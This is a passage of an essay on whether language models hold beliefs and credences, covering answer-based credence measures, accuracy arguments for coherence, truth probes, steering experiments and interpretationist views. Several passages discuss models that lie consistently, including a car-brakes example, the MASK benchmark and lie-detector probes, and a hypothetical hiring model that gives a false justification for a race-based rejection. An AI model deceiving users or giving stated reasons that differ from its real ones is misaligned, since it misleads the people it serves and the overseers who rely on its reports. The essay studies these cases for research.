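credence = assent / (assent + dissent) = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75

Listing every way of agreeing or disagreeing would be difficult, so Hofweber and colleagues suggest that researchers can approximate the result using only "yes" and "no". Experiments can determine how good the approximation is for a particular model.

The definition allows a model to be incoherent. Its credence in the negation comes from a separate question, whether it is the case that Oslo is not in Norway. If the model gave assent a probability of 0.32 and dissent 0.48, its credence in the negation would be 0.40. Adding the 0.75 for the original claim gives 1.15, which violates the rule that the two credences must sum to 1. Hofweber and colleagues intend this possibility. If they had defined the credence in the negation as whatever remained, it would be no achievement for a model to satisfy the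 rule, because every model would do so automatically.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider the same formula under a different name and reject it. They point out that replies such as "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" express an attitude to the claim, but the formula leaves them out. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.03, "no" 0.01 and "I'm not sure" 0.96, MAC assigns it a credence of 0.75, the same as the model that mostly answered "yes".

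Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies that mention confidence because they want to ask whether a model says "I am certain" only when its credence is high. This would be circular if the statement helped to determine the credence. They suggest treating "I am quite sure that *p*" as agreement with *p* plus a comment about the speaker. But "I'm not sure" contains no agreement to separate out, so the suggestion doesn't help with the model that is nearly always unsure.

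Keeling and Street also object that rewording a question can change the probabilities without changing its meaning. Asking a model "Is Oslo in Norway?" may give a different result from asking "Is it true that Oslo is in Norway?" MAC avoids ambiguity by fixing the wording, but that doesn't show that the chosen wording reveals the model's credence better than another. The probabilities also depend on the temperature setting. If "yes" is three times as likely as "no" at a temperature of 1, the credence is 0.75. Halving the temperature makes "yes" nine times as likely and raises the credence to 0.90, although the model's weights have not changed. Keeling and Street think the temperature problem can reasonably be solved by using the temperature from training, typically 1, but they see no obvious solution to the wording problem.

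One way around this problem is to use more than one question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models to respond to each case in 16 ways, including stating a probability, making a decision and accepting or refusing a bet. They treated each response as an imperfect sign of one underlying degree of belief. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the responses predicted the others well. An unusual answer to one wording would then be a measurement error, not a change in the underlying degree of belief. This approach keeps the idea that answers reveal credences but gives up MAC's claim to define a credence by one question.

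Asking a model more questions does not help if it lies. Hofweber and colleagues say that MAC captures only "revealed belief", the belief a model's answers express. Suppose a model believes that a used car has faulty brakes but tells a buyer that they work. MAC would still assign the model a high credence that the brakes work. To call the answer a lie, someone would need to identify the belief independently of the answer, and Hofweber and colleagues are unsure whether that is possible.

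*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) offers a partial remedy. It compares a model's statements with beliefs that researchers elicit separately, and checks whether those beliefs stay the same across related questions. This could catch the model that lies to a buyer but tells a mechanic the truth, but not one that tells everyone the same lie, because researchers also infer the beliefs from the model's answers. A changed answer also isn't always a lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a change of context can easily alter what a model appears to believe, and that models often treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

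### Why credences should obey the rules of probability

Even if MAC measures a model's credences, that does not explain why they should be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues rely on an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. If the aim is truth, a credence should be close to 1 for a true claim and close to 0 for a false one. The Brier score measures how far credences fall short of this. It is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and its ideal value (1 or 0), so a lower score is better.

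Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation, which add up to 1.2. Lowering each by 0.1 gives 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1.

| Credences in the claim and its negation | Score if the claim is true | Score if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The coherent pair, 0.6 and 0.4, scores better by 0.02 whether or not the claim is true. The model would therefore be more accurate with that pair, and showing this requires no evidence about the claim. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the rules of probability, there are others that obey the rules and are more accurate however the world turns out. Under the Brier score, no alternative is certain to be more accurate than credences that already obey the rules.

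Incoherent credences can still be more accurate than some coherent ones. If the claim is true, the incoherent pair of 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.34, better than the 0.50 for a coherent 0.5 and 0.5. The argument depends on squaring the gaps. If they are added without squaring, both pairs in the table score 0.8 if the claim is true and 1.2 if it is false, so neither pair is better. Defenders therefore have to explain why squared error, or something like it, is the right measure of inaccuracy.

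The argument does not apply to a pre-trained model, because its credences are not supposed to be accurate about the world. If 70 per cent of the relevant texts answer yes to a question, and 50 per cent answer yes to the opposite question, then a good predictor of text should give 0.7 and 0.5.

Training a model to be truthful may not push its MAC credences towards accuracy. Suppose developers give a model one point for each correct answer and none for a wrong one, and the evidence makes a claim 60 per cent likely. If the model answers "yes" 60 per cent of the time and "no" 40 per cent of the time, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points per question. If it always answers "yes", its expected score is 0.60. This training rewards true answers, but it pushes the probability of "yes" towards 1 when the evidence supports only 0.6. Joyce's argument would still apply to the model's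 credences, but the probability of "yes" would no longer be a good measure of them. MAC works better for models whose training rewards them for giving each answer a probability that matches its chance of being correct.

### Changing beliefs over time

Hofweber and colleagues apply these norms only to the beliefs a model holds at one time. They deny that norms of belief revision, such as the Bayesian rule, apply to current models. Developers can change a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it or editing its weights, but these changes are imposed from outside, more like a blow on the head than learning from evidence. People get evidence from perception and conversation, and in 2024 Hofweber and colleagues saw no clear equivalent for language models. They add that a model's beliefs should still fit together after an edit.

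Their own description of human evidence makes this hard to accept. A user who pastes an atlas entry into a conversation is telling the model something, much as one person tells another. Models that search the web or run code can get evidence that way too, which is also a problem for Stoljar and Zhang's evidence premise. Researchers can also state the Bayesian rule in terms of MAC, by comparing a model's credence before and after it reads a document. Imran and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to pre-trained models in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* and found that the larger and more capable ones came closer to the rule.

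Hofweber and colleagues could reply that a model can follow a pattern without being subject to a norm. People who write about evidence often reason sensibly, so a model that predicts their writing well will tend to reproduce sensible changes of mind.

A narrower doubt is whether a model treats a document as evidence. If a user pastes in a passage that puts Oslo in Sweden and the model then answers "Sweden", it might have taken the passage as a report about the world or as the start of a story. The Bayesian rule applies only if it took the passage as a report. Models that read documents and use tools have plenty of material that could serve as evidence, so the difficulty now is telling when they use it that way.

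### Contradictions that good prediction would produce

Even when coherence norms apply to a model, a contradiction in its answers may not be a failure of rationality. Suppose a truthfully trained model says in one conversation that a daily glass of wine is good for the heart, and in another that it isn't. Both claims appear often in the text it learned from. According to Hofweber and colleagues, the model is subject to conflicting requirements to capture that text and to be truthful. The contradiction might reflect a failure to be truthful or success in capturing the text, and the answers alone don't show which.

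Hofweber and colleagues suggest controlling the training text. If a model had learned only from consistent text, any contradictions would come from the model itself. Nobody can do this with the enormous collections that developers use now, because there is no known fast way to check even a large set of simple logical statements for consistency. Hofweber and colleagues therefore pre-trained a new model on partly artificial text, and they report that its probabilities tracked the amount of contradiction in the text. They think this largely favours the view that rational norms are effective, but a model that only reproduced its text would show the same pattern.

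Coherent answers do not prove that a truth norm applies to a model either. Betz and Richardson pre-trained models on artificial text, then trained them further on text the models had generated. The models' degrees of belief gradually became more coherent, although the further training did not reward truthfulness.

The conflict is also smaller than it seems, because contradictory texts usually have different authors. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a hypothesis by Marks and colleagues that pre-training inclines a model to take on the character of whoever is writing. A good predictor of text would then produce praise for wine in the style of a lifestyle magazine and warnings against it in the style of a heart specialist, but would seldom produce both in the specialist's voice. If a model's output states that Oslo is in Norway and contradicts this a few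 lines later, with no change of speaker, the model has usually failed both at predicting text and at being truthful.

Researchers can separate the two requirements without building a new model by keeping the speaker and setting the same and changing only whether they ask about a claim or its negation. Any contradictions that remained could not be due to differences between authors, although a faithful imitation of a careless author would still contain a few.

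## The view that beliefs must be found in a model's internal representations

On the representational view of belief, which Goldstein and Levinstein associate with the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, a system believes that Oslo is in Norway only if it has an internal state that represents Oslo as being in Norway and plays the right causal role in the system. This state may not show in what the system says, so the view offers a way to look for a model's beliefs even if the model tells everyone the same lie, which would defeat any test based only on its answers. On the rival view, interpretationism, a system has whatever beliefs best explain its behaviour, regardless of what is inside it.

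Representing a claim is not enough for belief, and neither is guiding behaviour. A printed atlas represents Oslo as being in Norway, but it has no behaviour for that information to guide. A knee reflex guides behaviour without representing any claim.

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model itself doesn't use. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how this could have happened with Othello-GPT, the model trained on lists of moves. Its activations might have recorded only the moves so far. A probe that learned the rules of Othello during training could then have computed the board from that record, even though the model never did. The experiment that flipped a square on the board ruled this out.

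Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, accept that people have always attributed beliefs to one another without looking inside anyone's head, but they argue that models are a special case. Their first argument is that a model's behaviour is limited. To find out which of two claims a person thinks more likely, an economist can let her pick one and pay her a dollar if it is true. A model cannot receive the dollar, and it is not clear that it would want it. Their second argument is that researchers can read every number a model computes, change any of them, and start again from exactly the same state. This second argument is as strong as it was in 2024. The first is weaker, because most chatbots then did little except write replies, whereas models now carry out long tasks with tools.

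Herrmann and Levinstein also want to know whether the reasons a model gives are the ones it acts on. They imagine a model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. It might reject a woman because of her race and then write a sensible paragraph about her lack of experience. In Davidson's terms, her inexperience may be a reason to reject her without being the reason the model did so. The written justification can't show which reason the model acted on, so someone has to look at what caused the recommendation.

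### Claims and attitudes

Finding the concepts that are active in a model does not reveal what it believes. The philosopher David Chalmers gives the example of a model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The model might be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. Chalmers (2025) therefore argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should look for whole propositions, which are claims that can be true or false, and identify the model's attitude to each one. A state that represents Oslo as being in Sweden could be a belief, a goal, or a supposition the model has adopted to continue a novel.

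Chalmers challenges researchers to build a "thought logger", a system that would list a model's attitudes as they occur. In a chess game, the log might record the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. He also proposes "reason logging", which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that supported it. A reliable reason log would show whether an atlas entry in the prompt had led the model to answer "Norway".

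Nobody has built such a system. Most probes test for one proposition at a time, and researchers have to choose it in advance. Chalmers describes a partial advance by Feng and colleagues (2024), who used short texts about where people live. They trained one probe to detect names, another to detect countries, and a third to detect which name went with which country. By combining the probes, they could recover a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". But this works only for a fixed set of names, countries and relations. To train a probe for truth, researchers also need to know which claims are true. That is easy in a small invented world but much harder in the real one. Chalmers also sees no obvious way to extend probing from beliefs to goals.

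David Chalmers avoids arguing about whether models have minds by introducing "generalized" propositional attitudes, which a system can have without a mind. Even a thermostat has them, because it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70. Engineers can use these attitudes to predict what a model will do. But a thermostat does not respond to reasons, so finding a generalized attitude in a model leaves open whether anyone could fault the model for having it.

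### Information that isn't belief

Even in people, some states carry information and influence behaviour without being beliefs. The philosopher Stephen Stich called them subdoxastic states ("doxastic" means "concerned with belief") in his 1978 article "Beliefs and Subdoxastic States". An English speaker notices at once that "The cats is asleep" is wrong, so her mind must contain some information about the rules of English, but she may be unable to state those rules and may never have thought about them.

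Stich held that such states are largely cut off from the rest of a person's reasoning. Suppose a linguist's mind uses a grammatical rule when she listens to speech, and she believes that if English has this rule, Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar is seriously mistaken. If she also believed that English has the rule, she would conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But the state that stores the rule in her language system does not lead her to that conclusion. Beliefs, by contrast, can combine with almost any other belief. Someone who believes that Oslo is in Norway can use this belief to plan a holiday, answer a quiz question or work out which currency to bring.

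A truth direction in a language model might be subdoxastic. In written text, a false statement is more likely than a true one to be followed by a correction, so a model that detects falsehood will be better at predicting when the next word is "Actually". Such a state would carry information about truth and affect what the model writes, but it might not influence the model's conclusions about anything else. Steering alone cannot rule this out, because steering a subdoxastic state could also change what the model writes. To show that a state is a belief, researchers would need to find that changing it also changes conclusions the model draws by combining it with other claims.

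Some evidence suggests that models combine separate pieces of information in this way. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activated a representation of Texas and then one of Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model could combine the information that Dallas is in Texas with information about state capitals. The experiment did not involve a truth direction, though, and a model could reason from "Texas" to "Austin" without any state marking claims as true.

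### Early probes for truth

Burns and colleagues published an influential method for finding truth directions in 2022. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) doesn't require anyone to say which sentences are true. For each question, researchers write one text that answers yes, *x*⁺, and one that answers no, *x*⁻. They record the model's activations for both texts and adjust for the average difference between the "yes" and "no" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect which word was used. The probe then gives each text a number *p* between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

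loss = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + [min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))]²

The first term of the loss is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as credences in a claim and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by giving every text 0.5, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the numbers is close to 0. The numbers 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and the inconsistent pair 0.9 and 0.8 gives 1.13.

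Burns and colleagues found that CCS was about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, on average across six models and ten sets of questions. This suggested that a model might contain knowledge that its answers did not reflect, and that researchers could find it by looking for consistency.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) worked more directly, training probes on sentences labelled true or false. The probes were very accurate on similar sentences, but the data contained no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) added them in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing. It stayed low even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. CCS was also unreliable on negations, although its loss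 rewards a probe for treating opposite answers differently.

Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that many features besides truth minimise the CCS loss, so consistency is not enough to show that a probe has found truth. For example, a probe could ignore truth and sort questions by whether they mention Europe. If a question does, the probe gives the "yes" text 1 and the "no" text 0. Otherwise it does the reverse. Each pair adds up to 1 and contains a 0, so the loss is zero, as it would be for a perfect detector of truth.

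The proof leaves open whether CCS will find the wrong feature in practice, because a simple probe can find only features that it can read from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS on film reviews with "banana" or "shed" added at random to the end, and it could learn to distinguish the two words instead of positive and negative reviews. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it could learn to predict what Alice thought. A person's opinions are particularly hard to distinguish from truth in this way, because a consistent person's opinions also satisfy CCS's consistency condition.

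To test a model's coherence with a probe, researchers need to use logical relations that played no part in training the probe. If a probe gives a claim 0.9 and its negation 0.1, the model may have a coherent state, or the researchers may have trained the probe to produce numbers that add up to 1, as CCS does. Labels can have the same effect less directly. If "Oslo is in Norway" is labeled "true" and "Oslo is not in Norway" is labeled "false", a probe that fits the labels will also be consistent about those two sentences. Researchers could instead train the probe on simple sentences and their negations, then check whether it ever gives "Oslo is in Norway and Lima is in Peru" a higher number than "Lima is in Peru".

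### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein responded to these failures by proposing four criteria for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each comes in degrees, and the better a state meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

Accuracy requires a state to be right about most of the claims on which the model ought to have true beliefs. The main reason to attribute beliefs to a model is to explain why it succeeds at so much, and a state that is usually wrong could not explain that success. The state that Azaria and Mitchell's probes picked out failed this test once the sentences included negations. But high accuracy is not enough, because many other properties coincide with truth on any usable set of sentences. Researchers can only test claims whose truth is settled, and most of those truths are also easy to check online and widely believed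 in the West. A probe for "what most Westerners believe" would look very accurate but would mislead anyone who used it to learn what the model believes about free will.

Herrmann and Levinstein require a model's beliefs to be accurate. They consider requiring instead that beliefs be reasonable given the model's evidence, which might seem fairer because even a careful thinker will believe falsehoods if given false information. They reject this on practical grounds, since truth is easier to check and nobody knows which falsehoods a model should believe after training on most of the internet. Their choice is sensible for building a probe, but it means that a state can meet their standard of accuracy without responding to evidence at all, as a fixed list of correct answers would.

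Coherence has two parts. First, a state's readings should fit together logically and stay the same when a claim is reworded. A state that gives 0.9 to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and 0.3 to "the dog is to the left of the cup" fails this requirement, because both sentences describe the same arrangement. Second, the state should cover combinations of claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

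Uniformity requires the model to mark truth in the same way whatever the subject, so that a probe trained on sentences about cities also works on sentences about numbers. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that even closely related sentences can fail this test, because the direction that separated true from false statements about cities seemed to change when the statements were negated. Results were more encouraging in *How well do truth probes generalise?*, which compared many ways of training probes on the model Llama-2-13b-chat. On a new dataset, 36 per cent of the methods kept more than 80 per cent of the accuracy achievable by training on that dataset directly.

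Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the uniformity criterion is largely for the benefit of researchers. A model might track truth differently for each subject, and they grant that it would then have beliefs in some sense, though no single belief-like representation. Failing this criterion is therefore weaker evidence against belief than failing the others, as it could mean only that researchers need a better probe.

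The use requirement is that the model rely on the state as a thinker relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and that normally recommends the umbrella. If researchers shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that the state was guiding its advice. The record of moves in the imagined version of Othello-GPT would not count as a representation of the board, because only the probe, not the model, would use it to determine where the pieces were.

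Use is hard to test for in general, because what people do with a belief depends on what they want. A salesman who knows that a car has faulty brakes might warn the buyer or avoid the subject, and knowing helps him either way. Similarly, researchers cannot say exactly how a model's output should change with its beliefs unless they know what else influences the output.

The criteria would rule out many subdoxastic states. A state that stored a rule of grammar would not be uniform, since it would not apply to claims about cities or numbers, and it would not combine with other claims. But a truth direction could cover every subject and still affect only one kind of output, such as whether the next word is "Actually". Whether it counts as a belief depends on how much Herrmann and Levinstein require of a role "appropriate for belief", and they acknowledge that there is no comprehensive test for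 such a role.

The four criteria also leave open whether a model's beliefs must change sensibly over time. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its owner ought to change it in response to strong evidence against it, and that nobody ought to do what they are unable to do. On her view, then, a state that cannot change in response to such evidence is not a belief, even if it meets all four criteria. Goldstein and Levinstein think that a model's temporary judgements could still meet Helton's condition, even though its weights are fixed.

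### Testing all four together

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four criteria. They applied linear probes to the residual stream and to individual attention heads. The residual stream is the running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads are small components within a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

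The larger models' internal states strongly distinguished true from false sentences, so these models did well on accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence that the models use those directions. When Mendozza and Søgaard trained probes on varied data, they found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads, which gave the paper its title.

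The finding on uniformity improves on Marks and Tegmark's, but, as with CCS, the training itself favors consistency. Training a probe on many subjects fits it to whatever they have in common, so it is bound to be more consistent across those subjects than a probe trained on one. The finding still shows that the subjects share something a probe can detect, because varied training data would not have helped much if each subject had its own unrelated truth direction.

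Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence, which they measured by moving probes from one dataset to another and by using calibrated probes. A probe is calibrated if its ratings match how often the sentences are true, so that about 80 per cent of the sentences it rates at 0.8 are true. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support attributing beliefs to models on some standard accounts of belief, including a minimal form of functionalism, which defines a belief by the causal role it plays.

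This moderate score affects whether a model can be faulted for incoherence. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria require a state to be fairly coherent to count as a belief. Davidson held the stronger view that beliefs that fit with no others would not be beliefs. If a state's readings for claims and their negations were completely unrelated, we should conclude that the state was not a belief, rather than that the model believed many contradictions. A model can therefore be called irrational only if it is coherent enough to have beliefs but incoherent enough to break the norms. A moderately coherent model might meet both conditions, as people do, since nobody's beliefs are perfectly coherent. But there is no agreed point at which a state becomes coherent enough to be a belief, so one philosopher could call a model irrational and another could call it arational on the basis of the same score.

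### Steering a model to take back its answer

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) shows in more detail how such a state can guide behaviour. Yang and Jia asked three fairly small models questions that often produce wrong answers, such as one asking for a politician born in New York City. A model might say Hillary Clinton, although it correctly answers "Chicago" when asked where she was born. They collected wrong answers that the model's other replies contradicted in this way, along with some correct answers, then let the model continue writing to see whether it would take the answer back.

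The models seldom retracted their wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B did so most often, retracting 26 per cent of its wrong answers to questions like the one about politicians. On questions about the children of celebrities, one model retracted only 1.5 per cent.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a linear probe to separate correct from incorrect answers on three unrelated sets of general-knowledge questions. When they applied it to the models' own answers, it was poor at identifying the correct ones but much better at predicting which ones the model would retract. A model's uncertainty about its answer was a much weaker predictor of retraction. Yang and Jia conclude that the probe measures what the model believes at that moment, which may differ from what it can recall when asked.

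Then they steered the models along a direction they found by subtracting the average activations for incorrect answers in the training questions from the average for correct ones. They changed the activations only at the last token of the model's answer. The models retracted more than 70 per cent of all their answers when steered towards "incorrect" and almost none when steered towards "correct".

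The models also retracted correct answers. In one version of the experiment, Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the answer so that Llama couldn't stop there. Steering towards "incorrect" then made it retract 97 per cent of its wrong answers about people's birthplaces and professions, but half of all the answers it retracted were right. Retracting correct answers fits their interpretation, because a person who became convinced that a correct answer was wrong would also take it back. It also fits a less interesting interpretation, that steering only makes the model more likely to write words of retraction.

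Several details count against the less interesting explanation. Without steering, Llama stopped immediately after 74 per cent of its answers to those questions. When steered towards "incorrect", it almost never stopped there, and tended to add information, such as the person's birthplace, that could help it detect the mistake. Yang and Jia also tried steering on school mathematics problems that Llama had got wrong, pushing towards "incorrect" at the point of the mistake. In 20 per cent of these cases, the model then reached the correct answer. A habit of writing "that's wrong" would not be enough to fix a calculation. The state seems to influence what the model does next as well as what it writes about its answer, which is closer to the role of a belief.

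But the state does not reflect information that the model already has. The model can say that Clinton was born in Chicago, yet when it wrongly gives her as an answer, its internal state may register the answer as correct. In Stich's terms, the stored fact is cut off from the judgement it ought to change. People make similar mistakes when they answer quickly, but they often correct them after a moment's thought. In these models the separation was normal, at least when they answered without first working through the question. Yang and Jia excluded reasoning models, which often correct themselves.

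Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama to follow each answer with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer", and the share of wrong answers it retracted on the questions about birthplaces and professions rose from 26 to 85 per cent. The original probe's readings also came closer to the truth. Steering with the original direction still worked, and a push towards "correct" brought the share back down to 28 per cent. This suggests that the training made an existing state more accurate, which is what Hofweber and colleagues need if fine-tuning is to give internal states, and not just sentences, the function of being true. A sceptic could reply that the fine-tuned model always writes a verdict after its answer, so the probe may just be detecting the upcoming verdict. However, Yang and Jia had found the direction before this training, using questions and answers that contained no verdicts.

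## The view that belief is a pattern in what a model does

An interpretationist could accept all of Yang and Jia's results and still say that nobody needs to look inside a model to find out what it believes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if people can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes this alongside Davidson's similar remark that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what a speaker believes.

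Davidson reached this view by asking how someone could understand a stranger's language from scratch. Suppose a stranger says "Det regner" whenever it rains. An interpreter can conclude that the words mean "It is raining" only by assuming that the stranger has noticed the rain and is saying what she believes. Without some limits on what she might believe, the interpreter couldn't tell what her words mean. The interpreter therefore has to work out her beliefs and meanings together, starting from the assumption that she is largely rational. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains that, for Davidson, norms of rationality always constrain which beliefs we can attribute to someone.

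Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied interpretationism to ChatGPT in 2025. On their definition, which Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use three tests for whether a hypothesis predicts well enough. Its predictions should be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to work out.

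Saying that an apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground fails these tests, because the supposed desire doesn't help us predict when an apple will fall. But if a friend buys coffee because she wants some, we can predict that she won't want a fifth cup and may be back tomorrow. Atomic physics might in principle predict her movements more accurately, but no one could do the calculation.

An interpretationist would say that ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, has no beliefs, even though it might fool someone for an hour. Treating it as a lookup table, which pairs inputs with stored replies, predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes, better than attributing beliefs to it does. Current models are different, according to Lederman and Mahowald, because no description of their weights is simple enough to use for prediction. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history,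 the hypothesis that the model believes this predicts that it will describe Lu as someone who teaches, holds office hours and reads French. Grzankowski and colleagues argued that such explanations are compatible with the model's arithmetic. Interpretationists go further and hold that having a belief consists only in being explained well enough in this way.

### When incoherence removes the beliefs

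If the model then makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, it may still have beliefs about Lu, because we could predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. But if it gives wildly inconsistent answers to every further question about Lu, we can no longer predict anything by attributing beliefs about Lu to it. Lederman and Mahowald add that a model that answered every question on every subject this way would have no beliefs at all.

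An interpretationist would say that a model that contradicts itself often enough is arational, because it has no beliefs to criticise. Hofweber and colleagues could say instead that such a model has many beliefs and breaks the norms that apply to them, provided that its states have the function of being true. Interpretationism also supports Stoljar and Zhang's premise that thinkers are rational by nature, though it makes the premise depend on how a system generally behaves rather than on where its information came from.

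The assumption of rationality also keeps the test from being too easy to pass. Wilder, who co-wrote *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, points out that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences would rationalise any behaviour. If a model alternates between placing Oslo in Norway and in Sweden, someone could say that it knows the answer and wants to alternate. To rule this out, an interpreter has to say in advance what a rational agent with the model's information and purposes would believe and do.

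The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also treats belief as a pattern, but his dispositional account doesn't require the believer to be rational overall. Someone believes that Oslo is in Norway if she has most of the dispositions that people associate with that belief, such as saying so when asked, looking for Oslo on a map of Norway, and feeling surprised if she hears otherwise. If she has some of these dispositions and lacks others, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether she believes it. *How Beliefs Are Like Colors* defends a related view, that believing something means being disposed to act, react, think and feel in a pattern that people would recognise as taking it to be true.

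These accounts count feelings among the dispositions, so a model that feels nothing could only partly match the pattern. Narrower accounts, such as Robert Stalnaker's, leave feelings out. He defined believing a claim as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that claim and one's other beliefs were true.

Unlike Davidson's view, a dispositional account can attribute beliefs one at a time. Using "believe" in a deliberately loose sense, Schwitzgebel has suggested that GPT-4 might believe that Paris is the capital of France but not that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table.

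People who reject both views can still use the behavioural test. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes models as having "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief that Oslo is in Norway if we can interpret its behaviour as that of someone who believes it, whether or not this is real belief.

### Cappelen and Dever's argument from ordinary observation

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT has knowledge, desires, intentions and plans as well as beliefs. They start from what they think anyone can observe, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it correctly. From there, they reason that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows something believes it. They also reason that answering is an action, that actions come with intentions,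 and that intentions come with goals. They don't derive these connections from interpretationism or any other theory of mind. They claim only that the inferences are reasonable and would take strong evidence to overturn.

They reject the idea that a model's mistakes count against its having a mind. Young children give irrelevant answers, make things up and refuse to defend what they say, yet nobody doubts that they have beliefs. This comparison is a good reply to anyone who cites a handful of errors. But Lederman and Mahowald's case of a model that is inconsistent about everything shows that enough errors of the right kind would matter, so someone has to measure how widespread a model's errors are. The starting observation needs similar support, since a user of ELIZA could have wrongly reported that it understood her.

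Cappelen and Dever also respond to the objection that a model has no evidence for its beliefs. In their easiest case, a user tells ChatGPT the colour of her car and later asks what colour it is. On their view, the model's evidence is what she told it. Gottlieb and colleagues would deny this, since they think a model can't come to believe what a user types.

It is harder to say what evidence a model has that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the evidence is the model's own inclination to continue "The capital of Mongolia is" with "Ulaanbaatar". They don't think the model was told this by way of its training text, because a model that doesn't yet understand English can't learn from being told things in English. A trained model also knows some things that were not in the text and rejects some that were. They compare the model's inclination to an English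 speaker's sense of grammar. A speaker can usually tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say why, and her sense that something is wrong is evidence that it is. She acquired that sense from long exposure to English, much as the model acquired its inclinations from text.

The comparison with a speaker's sense of grammar is weaker than it looks. What counts as grammatical English depends largely on how English speakers speak and judge, so a sense of grammar trained on their speech is likely to be right. The capital of Mongolia does not depend on what anyone writes about it, so an inclination trained on writing needs some other connection to the facts. Cappelen and Dever can say that the people who wrote the training text supplied that connection, and they describe the text as the model's contact with the world. That would make the model's inclination a reliable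 sign of the truth on many subjects, but it would not show that the model treats the inclination as evidence.

They also suggest that the model believes the claim because it is inclined to assert it, and that this inclination is its evidence for the claim. If so, the evidence could never count against the belief, because a model that lost the inclination would lose both. They do allow for ordinary reasoning as well. When asked whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, ChatGPT cited the band's abrasive sound, its lyrics and the groups it inspired. These are good reasons, but, as with Herrmann and Levinstein's recruiting model, they may not be why the model gave its answer.

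### Why probing may need behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal methods are too fragile to settle questions such as whether a model has given a reason or an excuse, unless researchers also study the model's behaviour in many settings.

Friedman and Duede's main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. A barrister may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, and plan her speeches accordingly, without believing it. What she accepts depends on the stakes and the setting, while her beliefs should stay the same across settings and change with the evidence. A model's internal state could likewise guide its output, cover many subjects and be fairly coherent, but still be only acceptance. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe trained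 on sentences labelled "true" and "false" could distinguish acceptance from belief. They have the same doubt about fragmented belief, in which a person draws on different beliefs in different situations.

The concepts researchers use can also shape what they find. Probes trained on Othello-GPT to classify squares as black or white gave very different results from probes trained to classify them as "mine" or "yours". Herrmann and Levinstein raised a similar problem for truth, which is hard to separate from common opinion.

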